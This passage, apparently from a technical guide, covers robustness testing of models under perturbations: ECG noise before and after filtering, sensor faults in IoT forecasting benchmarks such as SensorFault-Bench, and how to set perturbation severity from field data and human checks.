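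The drift in this test had about 12 times the power of the random noise, so the columns don't show which disturbance is worse at the same level. The random noise had a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the signal, a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB. The drift was a 0.2 Hz sine with an amplitude equal to the signal's standard deviation, a ratio of 3 dB. The noise column also doesn't show that models tolerate random noise in general, because on another collection, CPSC2018, the same noise lowered ECGFounder's score by 8 points.

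Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepArrhythmia*, found almost the opposite for drift. Their system combines a language model with ECG tools and classifies single heartbeats. These are its F1 scores on 5,374 beats:

| Disturbance | All beats together | Average over beat types |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.848 | 0.561 |
| baseline wander, 6 dB | 0.843 | 0.541 |
| random noise, 12 dB | 0.841 | 0.541 |
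| random noise, 6 dB | 0.820 | 0.487 |

Random noise lowered F1 most for rarer types of beat. At 6 dB, F1 fell from 0.848 to 0.755 for extra beats from the ventricles, which the system recognises largely by shape, but only from 0.916 to 0.899 for normal beats. The researchers attribute this to noise distorting a beat's shape more than its timing. An average over all beats hides this loss because most beats are normal.

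#### Before or after the filter

The disagreement about drift probably comes from preprocessing. In *DeepArrhythmia*, preprocessing removes slow drift before the model receives the signal. Jia and colleagues added drift after preprocessing, and state that their 0.5 Hz filter would otherwise have removed it.

| Study | Noise enters | Loss from drift | What the loss describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepArrhythmia* | before the filter | 0.5 points over all beats | filter and model together |
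| Jia and colleagues | after the filter | 5 to 47 points on PTB-XL | the model if the filter is missing |
| Venton and colleagues | after the filter | under 4 points | the model if the filter is missing |

The models, tasks and perturbation strengths also differ, so the table doesn't measure the filter's effect exactly. Still, either 2026 result for drift could mislead if quoted alone. The small loss in *DeepArrhythmia* doesn't show that its model tolerates drift, and the collapse in FCN's performance doesn't predict how a model would perform in a device whose filter works.

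Some papers don't state whether they added noise before or after filtering. Li, Wei and colleagues, for example, built a fusion model for atrial fibrillation with a filter that passes 0.5 to 40 Hz, and tested it with drift, muscle noise and 50 Hz interference with two harmonics. Performance fell markedly under strong mains interference and more gradually under muscle noise. The filter would remove most of a 50 Hz wave, so they probably added the noise after it. If so, they tested the model on mains interference that would hardly ever reach it in the finished system.

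In a second paper, *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) report only a marginal loss at 10 dB for all three disturbances. They chose 10 dB because earlier work had measured it as typical of muscle noise, but they used the same level for drift and mains interference without such a measurement. Their training data already contained simulated drift, so the small loss under drift is less impressive than it appears.

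A tester should run the test with noise added at the electrodes and again with noise added just before the model. The first version shows what users will experience, because the noise passes through the product's own filters and resampling. The second shows how much the system depends on those filters and how a wrong setting or a software update could affect it. It should include only disturbances that could plausibly reach the model, such as 60 Hz interference that a 50 Hz filter fails to remove.

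*Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) describes a compact test of combined disturbances in defibrillators. It adds the disturbance from chest compressions at 0 or −3 dB and combines each level with six noise scenarios at 10 dB, ranging from no added noise to baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion together. This gives 12 conditions with 1,856 samples each. The study selects its decision threshold in the hardest compression setting without added noise, and states the condition for every result.

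### Noise in real recordings

Few studies check such results against noise that was already in the recordings. In *Benchmarking the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation*, Bender, Gemke and colleagues (2023) tested a model that other researchers had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. They used 3,514 ECGs from PTB-XL, some of which technical experts had labelled as noisy. For each kind of noise, they compared the model's accuracy on the ECGs with that label to its accuracy on equally large random samples without a noise label.

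| Noise label | ECGs | Accuracy with the label | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline drift | 305 | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| static noise | 478 | 94.6% | 96.8% |
| burst noise | 156 | 94.9% | 96.9% |
| electrode problems | 6 | 100% | 96.3% |

Real drift did not measurably lower performance, and the other two common kinds of noise lowered it by about two points. Six recordings are too few to draw any conclusion about electrode problems. The small losses are consistent with the large ones in simulations, because most hospital ECGs come from patients who lie still, and nobody controlled the strength of the real noise.

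Accuracy also understates the effect on patients. The published error rates are shares of all recordings. They correspond to 106 missed cases among the 1,097 people with atrial fibrillation whose ECGs had no noise label (9.7%), and 59 among the 417 whose ECGs had one (14.1%). Some of that difference could have other causes, since sicker patients may move more or be harder to record. The labels are also incomplete, so the unlabelled group probably contains some noisy ECGs, which would make the difference look smaller.

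Many systems reject noisy recordings before the model analyses them, and this filter needs its own test. The one in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) accepted 98.2% of normal ECGs and only 2.2% of the pure noise from the Noise Stress Test, but it also rejected many abnormal ECGs. It accepted 76.9% of a database of rhythm disorders and 51.2% of the ECGs in a group of rare abnormal rhythms. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because real recordings contain noise. However, the filter was most error-prone when the shape of the heartbeat differed strongly from normal, so it tends to discard recordings from the patients whom the device should find. A tester should count rejections separately for each diagnosis, on both clean and noisy data, and treat a rejected recording of a dangerous rhythm as a missed case unless the device asks for a new recording in time.

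## Faults in IoT and industrial sensors

A doctor can often see that an ECG is noisy, but nobody looks at most readings from factory sensors or from the internet of things (IoT), the small networked sensors in homes and buildings. A model may therefore use wrong values for weeks.

A *sensor fault* is an error in the measuring chain that leaves the measured process unchanged. A tester can therefore add a fault to recorded data and keep the original correct answer.

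### One temperature series with eight faults

Suppose a sensor in a cold store records the temperature every ten minutes, and a model uses six readings to forecast the next hour. The store's long-term average temperature is 5.0 °C. In the table, $x_t$ is the true temperature at reading $t$, starting from $t = 0$.

| Fault | Recorded value | 0 min | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
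| none | $x_t$ | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| offset | $x_t + 1$ | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| progressive drift | $x_t + t/5$ | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| lost gain | $5 + 0.5\,(x_t - 5)$ | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| noise | $x_t + \varepsilon_t$, with random $\varepsilon_t$ | 4.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| spike | $x_t + 15$ at one reading | 4.0 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
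| stuck value | $x_1$ from 20 min on | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| gap | no value | 4.0 | 4.4 | – | – | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| wrong timing | $x_{t/2}$ | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The last row shows a signal stretched to twice its length, with values between readings filled in along a straight line.

The formula for lost gain shrinks the swings around the average, as does halving *standardised* data (readings minus their average, divided by their standard deviation). A real amplifier that loses half its gain may instead halve each reading's distance from the sensor's zero point. If that point is 0 °C, the readings become 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.9, 3.0 and 2.6, and the store looks far too cold.

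The word "drift" also has several meanings. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a constant offset. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) lists constant bias and growing drift as separate faults, and *Tureis* (Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari, 2026) also defines drift as an error that grows. In the ECG tests, drift was a slow wave. Scores for "drift" from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared without first checking the formulas.

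A constant offset approximates slow ageing reasonably well, because a sensor that drifts by 1 °C a year changes by only about 0.01 °C over a four-day input window. Fast drift needs a separate test because it looks like a real trend, which a forecasting model may extrapolate.

### Faults that leave plausible values

A gap in regular readings is easy to notice. Of the other faults in the table, only the spike would fail a simple range check. The rest produce readings between 3.8 and 7.0 °C, which look normal for this store.

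Windmann and colleagues note that software can flag missing readings for a model, but a stuck sensor keeps reporting plausible values, which only a separate fault detector could flag. Many live systems lose the information about which readings are missing because they fill gaps with the last good reading. Filling the gap in the table this way gives 4.0, 4.4, 4.4, 4.4, 6.0, 5.2, the same values as if the sensor had stuck for two readings.

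Brandt and colleagues show how much fault detection could help. They tested ten faults on nine datasets, with models that estimate a quantity that is hard to measure, such as tyre temperature, from other sensors. In one model, whose training included randomly blanking out whole channels, undetected faults raised the error by an average of 48%. When they assumed a perfect detector and replaced the faulty channel with its average from the training data, the error rose by only 3.4%.

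Across all the models tested, stuck values increased the error most, nearly doubling it on average, and mild clipping increased it least, by 7%. But in these tests, a stuck sensor jumps to a fixed level up to three standard deviations above average. That is easier to detect than a sensor that freezes at its last reading, which is the fault described in the table.

Borhani and colleagues tested their fault detector, Tureis, on data from five smart homes with one to nine residents. Tureis learns from fault-free data to reconstruct each sensor's activity over five minutes from that of the other sensors. When the reconstruction fails badly for one sensor, Tureis flags that sensor, ignores it from then on and keeps checking the rest. It found every sensor with strong noise or growing drift. It was less reliable at finding sensors that were silent or stuck at a normal value, and spikes were the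 hardest to detect. A silent motion detector may be working properly, since it reports only when somebody moves.

The perfect score for drift may not apply to slow drift. For numeric sensors, Tureis uses how often readings arrive and how much they jump, but not their level. A constant offset or slow drift would leave these features almost unchanged, so the drift in the test was probably steep. The study also measured only whether Tureis found the faulty sensor, not whether the heating or alarms that rely on the sensors kept working correctly.

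### Several sensors at once

If one of three temperature sensors in a cold store is wrong, the system can rely on the two that agree, but this fails if all three are wrong in the same way. Windmann and colleagues cite a buoy on which a low battery affected every temperature sensor. A fault in a shared converter, clock or network link can have the same effect.

Tests with one faulty channel at a time, like those of Brandt and colleagues, can't reveal this weakness. Borhani and colleagues added up to five faults to a home at once and found that Tureis located the faulty sensors better than two older methods did. However, they chose the faults at random, which doesn't imitate the failure of a shared battery. A tester should list which sensors share a part and give each group the same fault at the same time.

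### Sensor fault or real change?

If the cold store's compressor weakens, the temperature really rises and the model should raise an alarm. A drifting sensor can produce the same readings while the store stays cold. Looking at one sensor, no model can distinguish the two. A second sensor helps, except when both have the same fault:

| What happens | Sensor A | Sensor B | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
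| sensor A drifts | rises | steady | check sensor A |
| compressor weakens | rises | rises | temperature alarm |
| shared power supply fails | rises | rises | check both sensors |

To separate the last two rows, the system needs other information, such as the compressor's power consumption or the supply voltage.

A test that adds 1 °C to both channels of a recording therefore also needs to specify whether the change represents a sensor fault or a change in the process. A sensor fault leaves the correct forecast unchanged, but a process change requires a new one, which the recording doesn't contain because a warmer store would also have made the compressor run longer. Windmann and colleagues leave process changes out of their benchmark for this reason. A tester can get the correct forecast for a process change from records of real breakdowns or from a simulator of the plant.

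A test set needs both sensor faults and real equipment faults, because a model that ignored every unusual reading could do well on the sensor faults and still miss a failing compressor.

### SensorFault-Bench

SensorFault-Bench, the benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, tests forecasting models on four datasets. Each model receives 96 hours of hourly readings.

| Dataset | Input channels | What the model forecasts |
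|---|---|---|
| Beijing air quality | 12 | fine particles, next 6 hours |
| Penmanshiel wind turbine | 65 | power, next 6 hours |
| ETTh1, an electricity transformer | 7 | all 7 channels, next 96 hours |
| Traffic, San Francisco Bay Area freeways | 862 | all 862 channels, next 96 hours |

The benchmark scores eight faults. SD is the channel's standard deviation in the training data.

| Fault | Mildest to strongest setting |
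|---|---|
| Drift (constant offset) | 0 to 0.75 SD |
| Attenuation (lost gain) | multiplied by 1 to 0.25 |
| Noise | standard deviation of 0 to 1 SD |
| Spike | 0 to 7.5 SD, at one reading per channel |
| TimeStretch | half the window stretched 1 to 5 times |
| TimeCompress | half the window compressed 1 to 10 times |
| StuckSensor | 0 to 95 readings frozen |
| MissingData | 0 to 48 readings lost, filled with the last good value |

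MissingData affects every channel at once. The other faults affect randomly chosen channels, and the number of channels usually rises with severity, from one to at most half of them. Higher severity also makes a fault stronger. These ranges are meant to stress models, not to estimate how strong faults are in the field.

The faults change only the input. The forecast target stays the recorded future value, even when the model has to forecast the faulty channel.

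Seven other fault families are for training only: linear and curved drift, constant and growing gain errors, hard and soft clipping, and bursts of lost packets. They let developers train on faults without training on the scored ones, a practice ImageNet-C has a rule against. Some closely resemble the scored faults, though. Lost packets, for example, leave short runs of repeated values, much like StuckSensor. Good results after such training therefore show that a model can cope with similar faults, but don't show that it can cope with entirely unfamiliar ones.

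#### Three quantities

For each fault $p$, the benchmark averages the squared forecast error over all severities, which gives $\mathrm{MSE}_p$. It then reports:

- **Clean error**, $\mathrm{MSE}_c$, with no fault.
- **Fault-time error**, $\mathrm{MSE}_w = \max_p \mathrm{MSE}_p$, under the fault that harms this model most.
- **Degradation**, the ratio $D_w = \mathrm{MSE}_w / \mathrm{MSE}_c$.

This degradation is the error during a fault divided by the clean error, so 1 means no loss, whereas the image tests use a difference. As with accented speech, a model that degrades little can still have a large error. On Traffic, a forecaster that repeats the previous day goes from a clean error of 1.270 to 1.537 during faults, a ratio of 1.21. PatchTST, a neural network that reads the series in short segments, goes from 0.453 to 0.759, a ratio of 1.68. But the simple forecaster's error with intact sensors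 is larger than PatchTST's error under its worst fault.

#### Clean rankings and fault rankings

The table gives the best of seven forecasters on each quantity. GRU, ModernTCN, TSMixer and DLinear are other forecasting models trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Lowest clean error | Lowest degradation | Lowest fault-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | GRU, 0.281 | TSMixer, 1.15 | GRU, 0.352 |
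| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 1.06 | GRU, 0.368 |
| ETTh1 | PatchTST, 0.431 | GRU, 1.06 | DLinear, 0.548 |
| Traffic | PatchTST, 0.453 | DLinear, 1.18 | ModernTCN, 0.728 |

On three of the four datasets, the model with the lowest clean error wasn't the best under faults. The best model in each case stayed the same when Windmann and colleagues repeated the training with two other random seeds. But some margins are small, and when mild faults got more weight, PatchTST also had the lowest error under faults on Traffic.

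The same architecture can be robust or fragile depending on the training run. Three runs of PatchTST on the Beijing data had nearly equal clean errors (0.330 to 0.338) but degradations of 1.35, 1.38 and 3.46. The model with the largest degradation was extremely sensitive to spikes, which a tester could not have predicted from its clean error. Testers should therefore test the exact model to be deployed, and test it again after retraining.

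Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecaster used without training on these datasets, was weak on each of them, either on clean data or under faults. On the wind turbine, its clean error (0.401) was higher than that of a forecaster that repeats the last value (0.389), and on the Beijing data the two errors were almost equal. On ETTh1 and Traffic, its clean error was acceptable, but its degradation was the highest of all seven models (1.45 and 1.91, respectively). Stuck sensors did the most harm on both. Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 may treat a frozen channel as a stable process, but they didn't test this explanation.

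Which fault is worst depends partly on what the model forecasts. Noise and other wrong values usually did the most harm on the Beijing and wind-turbine data, while stuck or missing values usually did the most on ETTh1 and Traffic. When the seven models forecast only the oil temperature in ETTh1, 96 hours ahead, the worst fault changed from stuck or missing values to noise or lost gain for all of them.

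#### Which training methods helped

The next table gives the average change in degradation for five methods. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial training | −0.136 | −0.059 | 0.000 | +0.023 |
| training with random disturbances | −0.146 | −0.036 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| training on the seven extra fault families | −0.039 | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.025 |
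| combining several models | +0.007 | −0.023 | −0.005 | −0.019 |
| RevIN | +0.053 | +0.110 | +0.124 | +0.267 |

The first two methods helped where wrong values were the main problem. On Traffic, where missing and stuck values did the most harm, adversarial training lowered both the clean error and the error during faults, but degradation rose because the clean error fell more.

Training on the extra faults reduced average degradation on Traffic, but most of the reduction came from PatchTST, whose degradation fell by 0.174. Degradation rose for two of the other four models. With other random seeds, the average on Traffic still improved, but the average on the Beijing and wind-turbine data sometimes got worse.

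RevIN subtracts each channel's average over the input window, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps after the forecast. It lowered the error on clean data for ETTh1 and Traffic but raised the average error during faults on all four datasets. This may be because RevIN adds the window's average back at the end, including any sensor offset. In the cold store, a 1 °C offset raises that average by 1 °C, so the whole error ends up in the forecast.

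Windmann and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to screen models before deployment. It is still unknown whether the rankings hold for faults recorded in real installations.

### Dropped and swapped readings

Some network protocols do not resend lost readings or put late ones back in order. Benedick, Robert and Le Traon (2021), in *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings*, tested both problems on 20 public sensor datasets with seven classification methods. They kept only models with accuracy above 90% on clean data, which left 53 models on 13 datasets. They then dropped or swapped 1% to 20% of the readings, moving swapped readings by up to ten positions.

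Dropped readings did little harm, because the researchers replaced each one with the average of its neighbours. In the cold store, a lost reading of 5.0 would become (4.4 + 5.8)/2 = 5.1. The main exception was WEASEL, a method that turns a series into word-like patterns. It lost 21% to 41% of its accuracy on the FordA dataset. A live system may not be able to fill gaps this way, because it would have to wait for the next reading. A realistic test should use the same filling method as the product.

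Swapping readings is more harmful because it creates jumps that never happened. Swapping the 4.4 and the 6.0 changes the series to 4.0, 6.0, 5.0, 5.8, 4.4, 5.2, with two errors of 1.6 °C. The convolutional networks ResNet and FCN lost about 10% of their accuracy when 5% of the readings moved by up to three or four positions, and about 30% at the strongest setting. Three other networks lost 3% to 5% at that setting, but the comparison isn't fair because their averages cover 4 to 7 datasets instead of 13.

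The results were different on data from a model factory, where a light sensor sorts parts by colour. ResNet lost only about 1% at worst, while two of the networks that had seemed robust lost more than 10%. Benedick and colleagues also tried to predict from a dataset's characteristics whether swaps would harm a model, but for the neural networks the predictions were right at most 43% of the time. A tester therefore has to run the test on the system's own data rather than rely on results from another dataset.

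### Sensors that move

A fitness band can measure acceleration correctly and still mislead a model because it has turned on the wrist. If a motion sensor reports acceleration $\mathbf{a}$ along three axes, a rotation $R$ changes the readings to

$$\mathbf{a}' = R\,\mathbf{a}$$

An accelerometer at rest might read (0, 0, 9.8) metres per second squared. After a 30-degree turn about the first axis, it would read (0, 4.9, 8.5) or (0, −4.9, 8.5), depending on the direction. The magnitude is still 9.8, so a range check would not detect the turn. The axes have to change together, like the leads of an ECG, so the tester should apply the same rotation to all three, and to any gyroscope readings.

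Rotating the sensor data cannot imitate moving the band from the wrist to the upper arm, because the wrist and upper arm move differently. The tester therefore needs recordings of people who wear sensors in both places at once.

The benchmarks above provide no evidence on either change. Brandt and colleagues use a heart-rate dataset from a wrist-worn device with motion sensors, but they disturb single channels and don't rotate the device. Faults raised ModernTCN's error on that dataset from about 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute, but it was still the most accurate of the nine models under faults.

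The closest test of changed sensor positions is in *CARE* (2025), a system that recognises daily activities from sensors fixed in a home. It adds random shifts to the sensor positions on its map of the home, which tests whether the model tolerates an inaccurate map. Physically moving a motion detector to another wall would also change which part of the room it covers, and testing that requires new recordings.

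## Setting how strong each perturbation should be

A tester can easily simulate a sensor offset or a wristband turned by 30 degrees, but the result is hard to interpret unless they know how often such a change happens. The fault ranges in SensorFault-Bench, for example, are meant to stress models, not to match real installations. With field recordings, a tester can choose perturbation levels that each represent a known share of ordinary use.

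### From field recordings to test levels

For traffic noise at the doorbell, the procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of many real messages. The pause before the visitor speaks gives the noise power, which the tester subtracts from the power during speech. If the power during speech is four times the power in the pause, the speech alone is three times as powerful as the noise, which is 4.8 dB.
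2. Fit a distribution to the measured values.
3. Place the test levels at chosen percentiles.
4. Add one level beyond the expected range.
5. Have people confirm that the correct answer still holds at each level.

Suppose the SNR averages 15 dB with a standard deviation of 6 dB and follows a normal distribution. The value that a share $p$ of messages falls below is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_p = 15 + 6\,z_p$$

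where $z_p$ is −1.645 for 5% and −2.326 for 1%. The worst 5% of messages therefore lie below about 5 dB, and the worst 1% below about 1 dB.

| Test level | Messages with a lower SNR |
|---|---|
| 15 dB | 1 in 2 |
| 10 dB | 1 in 5 |
| 5 dB | 1 in 20 |
| 1 dB | 1 in 100 |
| −3 dB (beyond the expected range) | about 1 in 700 |

The last level shows whether performance collapses just outside the expected range, which matters if the road gets busier or the recordings were too quiet.

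The low end of the distribution is the least certain. Of two hundred messages, about ten would fall below 5 dB and only two below 1 dB, so the 1% level depends almost entirely on the assumption that the distribution is normal. The tester should compare the fitted curve with the lowest measured values. If doorbells on main roads form a separate cluster, they need their own levels.

When a disturbance is absent from most recordings, the tester should calculate percentiles of its strength from the affected recordings only, and report separately how often it occurs. If only one recording in 200 has missing audio packets, even the 99th percentile of packet loss over all recordings is zero.

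A tester can draw the strength at random for each input, as *RobustCLEVR* (2023) does for images, instead of using fixed levels. By drawing from a distribution fitted to field data, the tester could estimate the average error rate in use. But only about ten of 1,000 draws would fall below 1 dB, so fixed levels are better for finding where a model stops working.

### When the field recordings are too easy

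Hearing-aid researchers have collected many field measurements of SNR, and their studies show how such samples become biased. *Reasons for ceiling ratings in real-life evaluations of hearing aids* explains that very noisy situations are rare in such data partly because people can often reduce the noise or leave. Visitors at a door may also wait for a lorry to pass, or give up and knock, in which case the log contains no message from the noisiest moments.

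Choosing what to record can add more bias. In *The Acoustic Environments in Which Older Adults Wear Their Hearing Aids*, 20 wearers decided which situations to record, and the investigators then selected 349 of them for analysis. The SNR was 8 to 12 dB at moderate noise levels, but it is typically near zero or negative in very loud places, so a sample that misses loud places loses mostly the lowest SNRs.

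Suppose a team records the doorbell only on quiet, dry days and measures an average of 17 dB with a standard deviation of 5 dB. It would then set its 5% level at 17 − 1.645 × 5, or about 8.8 dB. If the true average is 15 dB and the true standard deviation is 6 dB, about 15% of messages fall below that level, three times as many as the team believes. To reduce this bias, the team can record street noise at fixed times throughout the year, count button presses that produced no usable message, and weight each site by its number of users.

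Levels borrowed from another field study need the same scrutiny. *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* tested listeners at SNRs of 20, 10 and 4 dB, based on field studies of older adults with hearing loss. The hardest level, 4 dB, was the most common SNR in noisy conversations, so testing a speech recogniser only at these levels would miss the rare extremes.

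### Checking the label with people

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* shows how to find the strength at which a perturbation begins to reduce human accuracy. For each of eight image transformations, the researchers made 1,000 altered pictures and asked five people per picture whether it showed a car. They measured visual change on a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 (all visual information lost), and used a statistical test to find the point on that scale where people became less accurate than they were on the original pictures.

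On ImageNet pictures, people tolerated a change of up to 0.48 for random colour shifts, 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are much smaller, the limit was 0.61 for frost and 0.60 for JPEG compression, compared with 0.84 and 0.94 on ImageNet. Testers therefore can't apply a limit from one dataset to another.

Participants saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, to make the comparison with machines fair. That is too short for checking labels, because checkers need to determine whether the information is still there. People who check the doorbell's messages should be able to replay them. Each listener should hear a given message at only one noise level, because someone who has heard the clean version already knows the words. The tester should mix in some clean messages to reveal careless listeners and wrong transcripts. The tester should also decide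 in advance how large a loss is acceptable, since a statistical test on 20 messages could easily miss a drop from 98% to 90%.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the approach with 14 corruptions and 7,718 participants. Human accuracy fell slowly at first, then sharply beyond a turning point. To save effort, a tester can locate this point roughly with a few widely spaced levels, then collect more judgments around it. Four kinds of noise affected people almost equally, as did five kinds of blur, so one human experiment may serve for several similar corruptions. Models still need separate tests, because at the strongest settings they performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise.

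### Fixed and calibrated scales

A fixed scale uses the same settings on every dataset, like ImageNet-C's five severities or the 24 to −6 dB of the ECG stress test. It saves the tester the fieldwork and allows comparison with published results. The choice of scale determines what the tester can claim:

| Scale | A claim it can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| numbered steps | model A beats model B in fog of severity 3 | how dense that fog is, and how often it occurs |
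| physical units | the model meets its target down to a visibility of 150 metres | how often visibility is lower |
| field percentiles | the model meets its target in all but the foggiest 5% of hours recorded here | results at other sites or in other years |

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests detectors that look for missing people in drone pictures, and sets the strength of perturbations in physical units where possible. Its three low-light levels reduce exposure by 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops. Vinaykumar and Kamasani didn't fit the levels to measurements from real incidents, so they don't claim that a level matches any particular event, but search teams can still compare the levels with their own conditions.

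Perturbations of equal physical strength can still differ in difficulty. At the highest severity, simulated smoke and dust each let through about a quarter of the light and left almost the same contrast, but the YOLOv11 detector found 39% of the people in smoke and 6% in dust. The dust simulation also adds coarse grain, which may explain part of the gap. Similarly, in *Matching laboratory and real-world listening environments with ecological momentary assessment*, the SNR at which human listeners understood half of the speech differed by 6.7 dB between the easiest and hardest background sounds.

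Numbered steps are even harder to compare between families. At severity 5, the six new families in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* changed the pixels by similar amounts, with peak signal-to-noise ratios between 11.4 and 12.8 dB. But one classifier's accuracy, which was 70% on clean pictures, ranged from 18% with salt-and-pepper noise to 47% with a large masked patch. JPEG compression at severity 5 changed the pixels far less (24.7 dB) but still reduced accuracy to 24%.

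The same step can also affect two datasets differently. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scale motion blur to image width, which gives a smear of 100 pixels in one dataset and 16 in the other. Most people are roughly similar in pixel size across both datasets, so the longer smear hides far more of a person. Even within one dataset, brightening every image by the same amount can reveal objects in dark scenes and wash them out in bright ones.

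Fixed steps can also favour one model over another by leaving out part of the range. Shen and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's five severities covered only 33% to 59% of the range of visual change, depending on the corruption. For Gaussian noise, the severities left out almost all of the milder half. One model beat another on ImageNet-C's noisy images but lost to it when the test covered the full range. Even a test that covers the full range isn't calibrated, because it gives rare and common strengths equal weight.

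### When a mild setting does more harm than a strong one

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena et al., March 2026) shows that severity labels poorly predict how much a perturbation harms a model. Of its 49 perturbation types, 42 have three severities and seven are either on or off, making 133 settings. The researchers tested 11 vision-language models from four families and based their main averages on the nine that answer without a long reasoning step.

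They used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Removing the picture lowered the models' scores by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of vision. The table gives the average drop in score on MMBench, in percentage points, for two model families at low, middle and high severity.

| Perturbation | Settings | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
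|---|---|---|---|
| enlarging the picture | 1.5, 3 and 6 times | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| elastic distortion | strength 30, 80 and 180 | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| glass blur | blur of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| pixelation | scale 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 1.6 / 13.0 |
| JPEG compression | quality 80, 50 and 20 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

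Cutting brightness to a tenth lowered the nine models' scores by an average of 1.6 points. That figure may be too low, because an appendix gives a loss of about 4 points for the Qwen models alone. The mildest glass blur still did more harm, lowering scores by 8.1 points. Sixfold enlargement was the worst setting on MMBench for all 11 models, with losses of 26 to 34 points. Elastic distortion lowered scores by up to 29 points.

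How strong a perturbation looks is a poor guide to harm when comparing different families, but it is more useful within a family. On MMBench, the rank correlation between severity and loss averaged 0.71, where 1 means that every increase in severity did more harm. On MMMU-Pro, it was only 0.34.

Losses did not rise consistently with severity in 30% of model-perturbation combinations on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues argue that these reversals reflect true model behaviour, because they fixed the random settings for each picture. But a different sample of questions could still change the order of the losses, and a difference of one question (0.12 points on MMBench) is enough to count as a reversal.

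The reversal for glass blur is too consistent to dismiss as chance. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels and smooths the picture. In the benchmark's list of settings, only the amount of smoothing rises with severity, so the stronger settings may smooth away some of the grain that the swapping creates. If so, the severity scale is in the wrong order.

Some of the most harmful settings are also hard to find in the real world. Strong elastic distortion bends objects in a way no ordinary camera does, and few cameras look through frosted glass. Software does resize pictures, as Saxena and colleagues point out, but a sixfold enlargement is extreme. Enlarging a picture shouldn't remove information, so the large drop in performance needs an explanation. If the software crops the enlarged picture back to its old size, only 1/36 of the scene remains and the answer may no longer be visible. The list of settings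 gives only the enlargement factor, and Saxena and colleagues don't report testing the pictures on people. A tester who gets such a result should first look at the pictures the model received.

### Signs of a bad scale

If a perturbation has no effect at any level, like JPEG compression in the table, the scale may stop too early. The tester should extend it until the model's performance falls or people can no longer do the task, unless the highest level already exceeds anything found in the field. In that case, the result suggests that the model is robust to realistic levels of the perturbation. The disturbance may also never have reached the model, as when a notch filter removes mains hum from an ECG.

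Testing a perturbation at only one strength is especially risky. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested two models on 100 pictures with one strength of blur, chosen to be "non-trivial but not catastrophic". Both models lost 3 points, so the test could not show which would fail first under stronger blur.

If performance collapses at the first level, the scale needs milder levels, and if it drops suddenly at a higher level, the scale needs extra levels around the drop. In *COD10K-C* (2026), which tests the detection of camouflaged objects, the performance of two models dropped sharply between the third and fourth levels of blur, so their limit is somewhere between those levels.

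It is a mistake to leave out the levels at which models collapse if those levels occur in use. *RoboBEV* (2023), a test for vehicle cameras, uses severities chosen to avoid drastic losses, on the grounds that such losses might prevent reliable conclusions. This can help rank models, but it may hide a real failure. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's test, all three detectors found nobody at the darkest level, which represents dim dusk. In 300 real night pictures, only 2 of 759 people were found. A search team needs to know this before relying on such a detector after sunset.

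Accuracy scores should leave out perturbation levels at which people also fail. If listeners fail at 5 dB, about one message in 20 is too noisy for anyone to understand, and a better microphone would improve the doorbell more than a better model would.

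## Choosing a set of perturbations that covers the real variation

After setting sensible levels for each family of perturbations, the tester has to decide which families and combinations to run. "Coverage" can mean at least four things, and a set can be good in one sense but poor in another.

| The set covers | At the doorbell | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| every listed cause | every disturbance on the list appears once | causes that nobody listed, and combinations |
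| every distinct effect on the model | one kind of blur stands for several, if they harm the model alike | small differences between the blurs |
| every combination | wet lens, wet microphone and rain noise together | nothing on the list, but the number of tests explodes |
| every condition by frequency | settings drawn as often as they occur on the porch | rare conditions with serious consequences |

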